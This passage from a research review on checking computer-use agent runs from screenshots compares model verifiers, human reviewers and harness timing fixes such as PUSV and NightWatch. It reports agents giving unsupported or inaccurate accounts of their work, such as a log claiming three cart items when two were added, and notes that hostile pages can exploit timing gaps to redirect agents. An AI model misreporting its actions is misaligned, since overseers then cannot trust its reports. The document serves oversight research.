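| Intended action revealed while the model describes the changes | 43.45% |
| Descriptions, but no boxes | 42.11% |
| Boxes, but no separate description | 38.13% |
| Ordinary comparison in one step | 37.86% |
| Descriptions, but no screenshots for the final judgement | 34.25% |

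Boxes alone added almost nothing, and most of the gain came from making the model describe the changes before judging them. Revealing the intended action early lowered the score by 1.38 percentage points, which is small but larger than the usual variation between repeated runs. The last row, the most useful for a reviewer, shows that a model judging from the descriptions alone did worse than one that just looked at the two screenshots.

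*CUARewardBench* (2025) similarly instructs a model that judges single steps to summarise the visual changes before giving a verdict. Human reviewers can also write down what differs between s4 and s5 before reading what the agent said it was doing.

### Step descriptions from image pairs

Descriptions of single steps can also form an account of a whole run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built Behavior Judge, a system that has an agent attempt the same task several times and then selects the best attempt. Ten long runs would contain too many images to compare within one model's context, so the system first turns each run into a list of changes.

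For each step, a model receives the before frame, the action and the after frame. A red circle marks a click on the before frame, while moves and drags have their own markers. The after frame comes with an enlarged crop of the area around the pointer, and an outline on the full image marks the cropped area. The model's instructions are to ignore irrelevant differences, such as the clock, and never to assume that an action succeeded without clear evidence in the screenshots. For the bookshop's last step, the output might be: "The form closed. The account page shows 14 Mill Lane and a notice that the address has been saved." A second model then compares the attempts using these descriptions and the first and last screenshots from each attempt.

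The researchers tested this on 361 OSWorld tasks, with ten attempts at each by GPT-5 Mini. A single attempt by that model succeeded 49.8% of the time. The success rate after selection depended on what the judging model had to work with:

| What the judge received for each attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the change at each step | 60.2% |
| A caption for each screenshot on its own | 56.8% |
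| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A summary of three to six sentences | 55.0% |

The result for raw screenshots is not as bad as it looks, because the judge received only five images per attempt, spread evenly over the run, to keep the total at 50 and fit the context. Those images would have missed many decisive moments. The comparison with single captions is fairer because both methods had a model look at every screenshot. Describing pairs instead of single images improved the result by 3.4 percentage points, or about 12 tasks.

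Ma and colleagues found that descriptions without screenshots made judgements worse, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two models had different tasks. Ma and colleagues' model judged one step and could easily look at both images of that step, so removing them only took information away. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' judge compared ten whole runs, and the descriptions covered steps whose images it would not otherwise have received.

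The descriptions can be wrong. The researchers examined the cases in which Behavior Judge picked a bad attempt when a good one was available, and set aside those in which the benchmark's own script was at fault. Errors in the descriptions caused 8 of the remaining 12. In one, the user wanted a photo to have more vibrant colours. The screen showed a setting of -17.0, but the description gave it as 17.0. The model missed the minus sign even with the enlarged crop.

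The other 4 came from attempts that used code as well as the screen. In a task to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A", one attempt did the work with a script and confirmed the result. In a second attempt, the agent did not notice that its script had worked and started again by clicking. Behavior Judge chose the second attempt because the clicking produced a fuller and more plausible list of visible changes.

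A step description is therefore best treated as a guide to the images. A reviewer of a 200-step run can use the descriptions to find the five steps that involved the delivery address, then open the before and after screenshots for those steps. In the photo task, a reviewer who read only the text would have had no reason to doubt that the vibrancy had gone up, but the minus sign was visible in the after screenshot.

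## How accurately can people and models judge a run from its screenshots?

Suppose the bookshop customer gives the agent a longer task, to order a particular novel in paperback and have it delivered to 14 Mill Lane by Friday. The agent takes 46 actions, which leaves 47 screenshots. The last few show the order confirmation, with the right title and address. The estimated delivery date is the following Monday, but it appears in only one earlier screenshot, of the page where the agent chose the postage. A verifier that looks only at the end of the run will probably accept it, while one that looks at all 47 screenshots has to find that one line of text.

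A verifier's false positive rate is the share of failed runs that it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects. For both rates, human annotators' verdicts determine whether a run counts as failed or successful.

Simple agreement with the annotators can mislead. If 90 of 100 runs failed, a verifier that rejects everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

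κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each accepted as many runs as before but chose them at random. For the verifier that rejects everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

### Three ways to choose the images

The simplest design gives a model all the screenshots at once. According to Rosset and colleagues, the verifier that comes with WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of web tasks, works this way. The model receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no list of actions, and returns a yes or no. If there are too many screenshots, the verifier keeps only the last 30 by default. For the paperback order, it would drop the first 17, possibly including the postage page. Other verifiers use only the last few screenshots.

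WebJudge, the verifier of the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, selects the most relevant images overall. A model first extracts the key points of the task, such as the title, the format, the address and the deadline. It then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and the program keeps the high-scoring images up to a fixed number. A model judges the run from those images and the full list of actions. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because the agent may have made it up. Its weakness is that one limit covers the images for all the requirements, so several similar images of the order confirmation could outrank the postage page and exclude it. How likely that is depends on the limit, which Rosset and colleagues give as five images in one place and about 30 to 50 in another.

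Their own system, Microsoft's Universal Verifier, selects images separately for each requirement:

1. A model writes a rubric, which is a list of separate requirements with points for each. It works from the user's request alone, so that it can't tailor the requirements to what the agent did.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every requirement.
3. For each requirement, the program picks the few screenshots with the highest scores. Later images win ties because they are more likely to show the current state.
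4. A model examines the chosen images and writes down what they show about the requirement.
5. A model scores the rubric using this evidence. It has already scored it once from the text of the agent's actions alone, and a difference between the two scores can expose a claim with no basis.
6. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, and a model then gives the final verdict on the outcome.

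In the paperback order, "delivery by Friday" would be a separate requirement with its own images, so the postage page wouldn't be ranked against the confirmation page. In a real example from Rosset and colleagues, the agent had to find the best face wash according to two magazines and buy it on Amazon. The last of the 14 screenshots scored 10 for the purchase and 0 for identifying the right product. The best evidence for the product was four screenshots earlier.

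This thoroughness requires more model calls. One run with 47 screenshots and three requirements took 65 calls, including 47 to score the screenshots, although those 47 can run at the same time. The method also relies on better rubrics, to which Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their improvement in kappa. One early rubric, for a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, included a ticket price and two sets of links that nobody had requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Removing those three requirements changed its score to 5 out of 6, which was enough to pass.

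### Results on CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to compare the designs. It contains two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled the 140 runs in the first set. The second set has 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks, and at least two outside annotators managed by the company Browserbase judged each run.

The outside annotators practised on ten runs and then worked in two stages. In the blind stage, they saw the task, the agent's run and the unscored rubric, and judged whether the run had succeeded. In the informed stage, they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores and recorded whether they agreed. The majority decided the label for each run, and a third annotator broke ties.

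These are the results for the outcome of the task. FPR and FNR stand for false positive rate and false negative rate:

| Verifier and model | In-house set: kappa | FPR | FNR | Browserbase set: kappa | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
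| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the lowest false positive rate on both sets. The in-house figures probably overstate its accuracy, because Rosset and colleagues used that set to develop it and the annotators followed the team's own definition of success. The problem with the Browserbase figures is that they use labels from the informed stage, after the annotators had seen the Universal Verifier's reasoning. Against the blind labels, its kappa was 0.39, its false positive rate 0.05 and its false negative rate 0.62.

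Whether the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other depends on which of its scores is used. Two annotators judging the same run had a kappa of 0.57 in the blind stage and 0.53 in the informed stage. The verifier's kappa of 0.58 is close to these, but its blind-stage kappa of 0.39 is lower. Raw agreement in the blind stage was about 80%, both between annotators and between the verifier and annotators. People agreed less on how well the agent carried out its steps, with a kappa between 0.36 and 0.45, and the verifier's was 0.43.

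The table also shows that a stronger model mostly made the older verifiers stricter. With GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-4o, WebVoyager's verifier accepted 10% of the failed in-house runs instead of 45%, but it rejected 44% of the successful ones instead of 24%. WebJudge's kappa on the in-house runs fell with the same model change. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

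The Universal Verifier's higher kappa seems to come from its design, but its near-zero false positive rate also needed a strict model. Another test on the in-house set ran the verifier with the older models. With GPT-4o, its kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's verifier using the same model, but it still accepted 36% of failed runs. With GPT-5.2, it accepted none.

Even when the false positive rate is low, whether an accepted run is safe to trust also depends on how many runs failed. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 Browserbase runs succeeded, and that the verifier accepted roughly 12 of those and about 7 of the 89 failures. So more than a third of the runs it accepted had failed, even with a false positive rate of 0.08. On the in-house set, where more than half of the runs succeeded, almost every accepted run was a success.

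### The cost in missed successes

On both sets, the Universal Verifier rejected nearly a third of the successful runs. On the in-house set, it rejected about 26 of 81 successes and wrongly accepted less than one failed run on average. Some of its objections are trivial. An earlier version failed a run because the agent had assumed, without proof on the screen, that people can take most courses on Coursera for free. Rosset and colleagues added rules to separate trivial objections from serious failures, but didn't eliminate them. Using GPT-5 instead shifted the balance, with the verifier rejecting 21% of successes and accepting 5% of failures.

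Whether it is worse to accept a failed run or reject a successful one depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to release a payment after an agent's run would rather recheck a few good runs than miss a bad one. Someone measuring how good an agent is needs the two errors to balance, and the choice of verifier can greatly change the result. On WebVoyager, the benchmark's own verifier gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. The first verifier accepts many failures and the second rejects many successes, so the true rate is probably between the two.

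People who use verified runs to train new agents can tolerate losing some successful ones. In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated desktop runs for training and kept those that a verifier model judged successful. Annotators checked 100 of the kept runs and agreed with the verifier on 87. The researchers describe most of the other 13 as borderline. The check didn't include the runs that the verifier discarded, so it doesn't show how many of those were successful.

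A failure verdict based on the last few screenshots also needs checking. VeriCUA bases its initial verdicts on the last five available frames. Sun and colleagues found that 88.4% of its initial failure verdicts were correct on the WebArena benchmark and 83.8% on OSReward. When they kept only the failures that further exploration of the evidence confirmed, accuracy rose to 92.0% on WebArena and 92.7% on OSReward, but they had to set aside about half of the WebArena verdicts and more than two thirds of the OSReward ones.

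### What happened when annotators saw the verdict

In the informed stage of the Browserbase study, after seeing the verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed 34 of their judgements of the outcome (16.6%). They changed 31 from success to failure and two from failure to success, all in agreement with the verifier. The remaining change went against the verifier. The published rates imply that the annotators counted about 30 of the 106 runs as successes before they saw the reasoning and about 17 afterwards.

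One explanation, supported by an annotator's account, is that people overlook failures visible in the images. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It applied the right filters, so the annotator trusted the result, but the verifier identified a cheaper car visible in the filtered list. In another task, the agent named services offered at a UPS pick-up point. They sounded like normal UPS services, and the annotator relied on general knowledge to accept them. When the annotator rechecked the screenshots, none of the services appeared there.

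The other explanation is that people defer to a confident verifier. Nearly every change went towards its verdict, and the second stage asked directly whether the annotators agreed with it. A detailed written argument that a run failed is hard to resist, particularly for someone who has already spent time on the run and has no equally detailed argument that it succeeded. Rosset and colleagues take the changes as evidence that their verifier catches subtle mistakes, but their study can't separate the two explanations. A test that could would sometimes give annotators a wrong verdict with plausible reasoning and measure how often they change a correct judgement.

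Both explanations are probably partly right. Anyone can check the Porsche and UPS errors against the screenshots, so deference can't explain them. The annotators also didn't always defer, since their final labels still differed from the verifier's on about 9% of runs. But any deference would have raised the verifier's measured accuracy, so its scores are uncertain too.

Experts also disagree about whether a run succeeded. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks, labelled by expert annotators who agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. No model tested as a judge against these labels exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. Rosset and colleagues later reviewed 30 runs that the annotators had labelled successful and judged 8 of them to be failures under their own guidelines. In one of the 8, the agent was asked to open the item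 whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

### Turning images into text before judging

The Universal Verifier has a model examine images separately before the whole run is judged. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea that goes further. Its benchmark of 220 web tasks in English and Korean checks whether the agent's answer rests on what it saw. In one run, the user wanted a data analytics course for a beginner. The agent recommended a course as ideal for beginners without leaving Coursera's front page to open it. The recommendation was sensible, but the screenshots contain no evidence for it.

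The EVIDENT judge works in three steps. It first writes down the visible text in the screenshots and important visual cues, such as badges, colours and the contents of photos. It then matches this evidence to the claims in the agent's answer and to a list of facts that people decided the agent had to check. Last, it decides whether the evidence supports each claim and fact. In the last two steps, the judge works only from text.

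Annotators and the judge sorted 126 runs into four groups: failures, successes without the necessary evidence, successes in which the agent saw the evidence but claimed more than it supported, and fully supported successes. The main judging model, Qwen3-VL-235B, agreed with the annotators on 91% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.864. Nam and colleagues then gave the same model the same runs in other forms:

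| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence extracted as text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, at reduced resolution | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, plus text already read from them | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The gap is large even for short runs. The judges that worked from images were at a disadvantage because they saw either blurred images or only part of the run at once, but anyone who gives a long run to a single model has to choose between the same two limits. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues similarly found that their Behavior Judge chose better attempts when given step descriptions than when given a few raw screenshots.

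Extraction can also permanently lose evidence. In one run, an agent recommended a table because of its round top and slim legs, which were clear in the product photo but missing from the extracted text. All three models that Nam and colleagues tried as judges got this run wrong, because the later steps couldn't look at the photo again. Agreement was lowest on tasks that depended on visual cues, at about 86% for the main judge. A reviewer who relies on extracted text should keep the images and check them whenever a claim is about how something looks.

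Agents also look less reliable when their answers are checked against the screenshots. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash appeared to succeed on 87% of the English tasks, but the screenshots fully supported its answer on only 56%. The agent hadn't verified the rest of its apparently successful answers, though they could still be correct.

### Auditing recorded failures

Most benchmarks use scripts instead of people or models to decide whether a run succeeded. A script may check a web address, a database record, a file or the exact words of an answer. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked those verdicts using 150 saved runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models judged every run from its reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models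 had disagreed.

The audit found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the script rejected its solution. One WebArena script failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. In the other 7, the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Given the sample size, the true share of wrong verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%.

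Dong and colleagues had the two models judge the runs again without the screenshots. One model changed 12 verdicts and the other 13. The first model found 8 successes that the scripts had wrongly rejected, down from 14, and the second found 6, down from 10. Agreement between the models (kappa) fell from 0.71 to 0.60. Even with the screenshots, 5 runs (3.3%) remained unclear because the published record didn't contain enough evidence. If a benchmark publishes only the agent's actions and a score, reviewers can't find many of its mistakes.

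The 15.3% also depends on who is judging. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, the two groups agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, but with the models at 0.19 to 0.32. The share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across judges. These runs include all those on which the models disagreed, so they are harder to judge than average. Dong and colleagues sampled no runs that the scripts had marked as successes, so the audit doesn't measure how many failed runs the scripts accepted.

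### How well do people catch an agent's mistakes?

Annotators in these studies have guidelines, time and a reason to be careful, while ordinary users often lack all three. Few studies measure how well ordinary users check a computer-use agent's work, and those are small.

The most direct evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with 12 people in each, all employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a program that shows an agent's plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots linked to the actions.

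In the first study, people supervised the agent while it worked on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant believed an entry in the text log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

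The second study gave people finished runs and three kinds of summary, each with links to the relevant screenshots. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% when given a checklist of requirements and assumptions. This ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between the summaries. People took about five to nine minutes on each wrong answer. When they accepted one, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is also what misled the annotator in the Porsche task.

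The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one built around the checklist. Half of the answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes for each:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

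The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them find more errors. Its small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary display. It also made people more confident when they missed an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the cause was its rows of green ticks, which marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it.

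This 54% can't fairly be compared with the Universal Verifier's results, which caught 92% to 99% of failed runs, because the researchers chose questions that couldn't be answered from any single screenshot, and the participants had a few minutes and no training in the definition of success. The result still suggests that a human reviewer isn't much of a safeguard if that person has only a few minutes and a plausible-looking record.

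*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a study in which 22 people did web tasks on pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or extra items slipped into the cart. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching a recording, which they could pause or skip. People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four, and less often for two.

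| Manipulative design | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Extra item in the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Terms hidden from view | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Compulsory account creation | 40.0% | 25.0% |

These aren't detection rates, because Operator avoided many of the traps by itself or stopped to ask, and people often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, without having noticed the trap. People reported noticing slightly fewer manipulative designs when supervising than when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the moving screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed too fast. Saved screenshots would at least remove the problem of speed, since a reviewer can stop on each one.

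Research on other kinds of agent points to the same overconfidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

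## What happens between one screenshot and the next?

When the bookshop agent clicked Save, the harness captured one image before the click and one after it. Several seconds passed between them, and the visual log has no images from that time. With typical timings, the step might have gone like this:

| Time | What happens | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness captures s4 and sends it to the model | an image |
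| 0 to 6.5 s | The model reasons and returns a click on Save | any written reasoning |
| 6.5 s | The harness clicks | the action and its coordinates |
| 6.5 to 9.5 s | The page responds while the harness waits | nothing |
| 9.5 s | The harness captures s5 | an image |

The first 6.5 seconds are the observation-action gap, the time between the screenshot given to the model and the harness carrying out the model's action. The screen can change during this gap and again during the wait that follows. A message can appear and vanish without being in either image, the click can land on a screen that no longer matches s4, and the harness can capture s5 before the page has finished responding. Any of these can lead a reviewer to misread the pair.

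### Measured gaps and waits

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and measured the time from when each screenshot was captured until the harness sent the click or keystroke. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Later work quotes this average as the figure for OSWorld, although it comes from ten tasks and one model.

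The usual figure for Android phones, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, comes from *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which ran five agents on three tasks, ten times each. The range runs from the average for the fastest pairing of agent and task to the average for the slowest, so some single steps probably fell outside it.

The model spends most of the time between screenshots reasoning, so the interval varies greatly between models. The OSWorld timings in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* imply roughly 16 seconds of reasoning per step for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a large model from Xiaomi.

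Developers usually set the wait after an action by hand. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* reports waits of 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official agent scripts. In copies of two of these scripts on the code-sharing site Hugging Face, *run multienv o3* has no wait by default and *run autoglm* waits one second. The example commands in OSWorld's user guide set a three-second wait.

No fixed wait suits every step. In the MiMo runs with fixed waits, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle after an action, but more than 15.8 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases.

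### Events that no screenshot shows

Li and Shi (2026) write in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* that an agent that gets one screenshot every three to five seconds misses notifications that disappear by themselves, most of any video or animation, and all sound. In one of their tests, a page rotates through five customer reviews and the agent has to count how many contain the word "excellent", which it can't do from a single screenshot.

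Suppose the bookshop shows "Address saved" for two seconds after the click and leaves the form open. If the harness captures s5 after three seconds, s5 looks identical to s4. The agent may then click Save again, and the reviewer sees two clicks with no visible effect and concludes that the agent kept missing the button. If the message had been "We don't deliver to this address", the images would not show why the save failed. Waiting longer before each capture would make the harness more likely to miss such messages.

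A screen recording would contain the message. OSWorld saves a video of each run along with its screenshots and actions. But the model didn't receive the video, so a reviewer who finds a warning only in the video can't conclude that the agent ignored it.

### Actions carried out on a changed screen

A stale action is one that was valid on the screenshot the model saw but is no longer valid when the harness carries it out, because the screen has changed. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an advert that loads late on the Forbes home page and covers part of the area where the agent was about to click, so the click opens the advert. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a phone call comes in while the model is reasoning, and a tap meant to send a message answers the call.

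In the bookshop's form, the box marked "use as billing address too" might sit just above Save. While the model reasons, the shop adds a banner at the top of the page, which pushes the box down to where Save was, so the click ticks the box. On s4, the click is on Save, the button the model chose. If the reviewer draws it on s5, the after frame, the agent will seem to have chosen the box, and the reviewer will call a sound choice a mistake.

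An agent can also click the right button based on out-of-date information. Jiang and colleagues built a test page where the agent is told to buy a ticket if the price is $600 or less. The price is $500 when the agent looks and $700 when it clicks. A reviewer who sees only the $700 confirmation will think the agent ignored the limit. A reviewer who also sees the $500 screenshot can tell that the price rose, but not whether it rose before or after the click. On another page, a login code expires while the model is reasoning, so the site rejects it and the agent seems to have mistyped it.

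Identifying controls by name instead of position solves only part of this problem. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents. Three avoided the misdirected clicks, and all three acted on page elements directly. But every agent failed when a value changed or a code expired.

How common stale actions are depends on what counts as a change. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* reports that with MiMo on OSWorld, the screen changed noticeably during the gap on 17.4% of steps. This count includes changes anywhere on the screen, most of them probably harmless. Among actions with a target, the area around the target changed in only 1.2%. On web pages chosen because they keep changing, that figure was 15.9% for a version of the agent that didn't check the screen before clicking. Staleness therefore probably doesn't explain a single odd click in an office program, but it could plausibly explain one on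 a live dashboard.

A hostile page or app can also exploit the gap deliberately to redirect an agent's action.

### After frames captured too early

An after frame is premature if the harness captures it before the screen has finished responding. Motion is an unreliable sign of whether it has finished, because a page can pause halfway through loading, and a clock or blinking cursor keeps changing after the response is complete. In the MiMo runs on OSWorld, 9.6% of steps began from a screenshot of a screen that was still changing.

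Suppose the bookshop accepts the new address, but the account page first shows a stored copy of the old one and updates it two seconds later. If s5 is captured during those two seconds, the site appears to have rejected the change, and the agent may repeat the whole edit. The log would then appear to show a failed attempt followed by a successful one, although the first had worked. Repeating an address change is harmless, but clicking "Place order" a second time may buy the book twice.

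The starting screenshot can also be taken too early. XLANG, the research group behind OSWorld, found that some benchmark tasks could fail because an application hadn't finished loading during setup. A reviewer who sees a half-loaded program in s0 should consider whether the setup, rather than the agent, caused any failure.

### Missing images in batches and outside the page

A batch action can have the same problems, and there are fewer images to show them. The gap between the screenshot and the action grows with each action in the batch, because even the last action relies on the screenshot taken before the first.

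The agent's own actions can also change the screen during a batch. Suppose a batch types "14 Mill Lane" and clicks Save, but the typing opens a list of suggested addresses that covers the button. The click instead selects "14 Mill Lane, Northfield", which is in the wrong town. The after frame shows this address in the form, and the reviewer may assume the agent typed it. The logged text rules that out, but only an image taken between the two actions would show the list. The harness can save such an image for the reviewer without sending it to the model, so the batch still takes only one round trip.

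Better timing doesn't help if the change happens outside the captured area. A page-only screenshot, for example, leaves out some dropdown menus. If the form's country menu is one of them, the screenshots before and after the click that opens it will be identical. The agent may click again and close it. The reviewer then sees the agent repeatedly clicking a control that doesn't seem to respond, even though each click worked. A screenshot of the whole desktop would show the menu. Anthropic recommends that the agent use the keyboard or a script instead.

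### Keeping frames from between the steps

Li and Shi's remedy is the Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI), a program between the screen and the model. It samples the screen about three times a second and keeps a frame as a keyframe if at least 1% of the pixels have changed since the last keyframe. The model gets up to five keyframes per step along with the usual screenshot. AOI also transcribes speech. With each action, the model writes a short description of anything new on the screen, and this text stays in its context after the harness removes the images.

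Li and Shi tested AOI on DynaCU-Bench, their set of 100 browser tasks with moving or spoken content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38 tasks with ordinary screenshots and 82 with AOI. GPT-5.4 went from 37 to 57, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 21 to 69.

Extra images explain little of this by themselves. Li and Shi added the parts one at a time for Claude:

| What Claude received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
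| Ordinary screenshots | 38 |
| A structured record of the run, with a list of the page's controls | 57 |
| The same, plus keyframes | 58 |
| The same, plus transcribed speech | 64 |
| The same, plus Claude's own descriptions | 82 |

The keyframes became more useful once Claude described them, adding about ten completed tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did worse with them, completing 45 tasks with everything switched on and 57 without the keyframes. AOI also made Claude worse at games, where the extra processing slowed its reactions.

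The keyframes are probably the most valuable part for a reviewer. A frame with the words "We don't deliver to this address" shows why the save failed, whether or not the model made good use of it. Li and Shi found that five ways of choosing frames worked about equally well for the agent, but they may not be equally good for a reviewer who needs one particular moment. An event shorter than about 300 milliseconds can fall between samples. A short line of text could also appear and vanish without triggering a keyframe, because the 1% threshold comes to 9,216 pixels on a 1280×720 screen.

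The descriptions are a searchable record of what the model reported seeing at each step. They can be wrong, and a misread number stays in the text after the image is no longer in the model's context.

### Checking the screen just before the action

Xu's remedy, Pre-execution UI State Verification (PUSV), takes a fresh screenshot immediately before each click and compares it with the one the model saw. It cancels the click if any of three comparisons shows a change:

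- The square of 160×160 pixels around the click point looks different. PUSV measures this with structural similarity, a score on which 1 means identical, and cancels below 0.92.
- More than 0.2% of the pixels outside that square have changed noticeably.
- A new window has opened with a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

PUSV cancelled every click in 180 trials in which Xu deliberately and visibly changed the screen during the gap, and none in 30 ordinary trials. It added less than a tenth of a second per action. It almost never caught changes that did not alter any pixels.

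Jiang and colleagues monitor the page's structure instead. While the model reasons, tools built into the browser record every control that appears, disappears or changes size, and every change to a label or text. Just before the action, the program checks this list. If the list is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the program cancels it and alerts the user.

The check was tested with OpenAI's sample agent on 14 changing pages, with ten runs on each. Without the check, the agent acted on outdated information at least once on every page, but it never did so with the check. A prompt telling the agent to be careful about page updates made no difference. The check takes less than 0.05 seconds and shortens the risky interval to the time between the check and the click, about 0.13 seconds.

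These results measure only the errors that the check prevented, so a program that cancelled every click would score just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that adverts and other harmless updates can cause needless pauses. The check also covers only the web page, so it wouldn't detect a desktop notification.

Both checks can improve the log if the harness saves what they collect. PUSV's fresh screenshot is a before frame from the moment of the click. In the banner example, it would show the billing box under the click point, so the reviewer would know that the page had moved. The browser's list of changes could show that a price had gone from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked. The harness should also log each cancelled click and the reason for it, or the reviewer will see the agent choose Save twice in a row without knowing why.

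### Watching the screen continuously

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* describes NightWatch, which uses a small model to watch the screen while the large one works. The small model has 0.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and a program sends it frames from a stream of ten images a second. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the page is still loading, and gives a probability for each answer. Simple rules turn those probabilities into three kinds of intervention:

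- Interrupt: if a new dialog, error or page appears while the agent is reasoning, NightWatch cancels the reasoning and the agent starts again from the current screen.
- Void: if the target has moved, changed or disappeared just before the action, NightWatch discards the action.
- Wake: once the screen has settled after an action, NightWatch captures the next screenshot, which replaces the fixed wait.

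The small model learned to detect when a screen has settled from recordings, which let the researchers see what happened after each frame. They counted a still frame as settled only if nothing changed for another second. The rules wake the agent only when the model's confidence that the screen has settled reaches 99%, although a backup timer can also wake it.

In one test, a colour-matching game, the agent chose the cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange square, and the agent's next click was correct.

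The researchers compared NightWatch with AOI and PUSV, using MiMo for every method. They ran 100 OSWorld tasks and 49 of the DynaCU-Bench tasks three times each:

| Method | OSWorld tasks completed | Steps with a screen change during the gap | Steps from a premature screenshot | Changing web tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 66.3% | 17.4% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| AOI | 63.0% | 8.9% | 3.5% | 37.4% |
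| PUSV | 67.3% | 12.2% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| NightWatch | 68.0% | 8.3% | 2.6% | 44.2% |

The rise from 39.5% to 44.2% on changing web tasks amounts to about two tasks out of 49, and results varied by four or five percentage points between runs. In a separate set of runs, the researchers' own version of the ordinary loop, with the same two-second wait, scored only 33.3%. With a smaller agent, NightWatch and the ordinary loop tied at 34.7%. The evidence that NightWatch saves time is stronger. On OSWorld, the time MiMo spent outside reasoning fell from 197 to 133 seconds per task, mostly because the agent stopped waiting longer than necessary.

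The comparison left out tasks with sound and removed AOI's list of page controls, so every method worked from screenshots alone. AOI's low score here therefore doesn't contradict Li and Shi's results. PUSV's score does reflect a weakness in the method, because comparing pixels can't tell a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. On live dashboards, PUSV completed 51.9% of tasks, compared with 70.4% for the ordinary loop.

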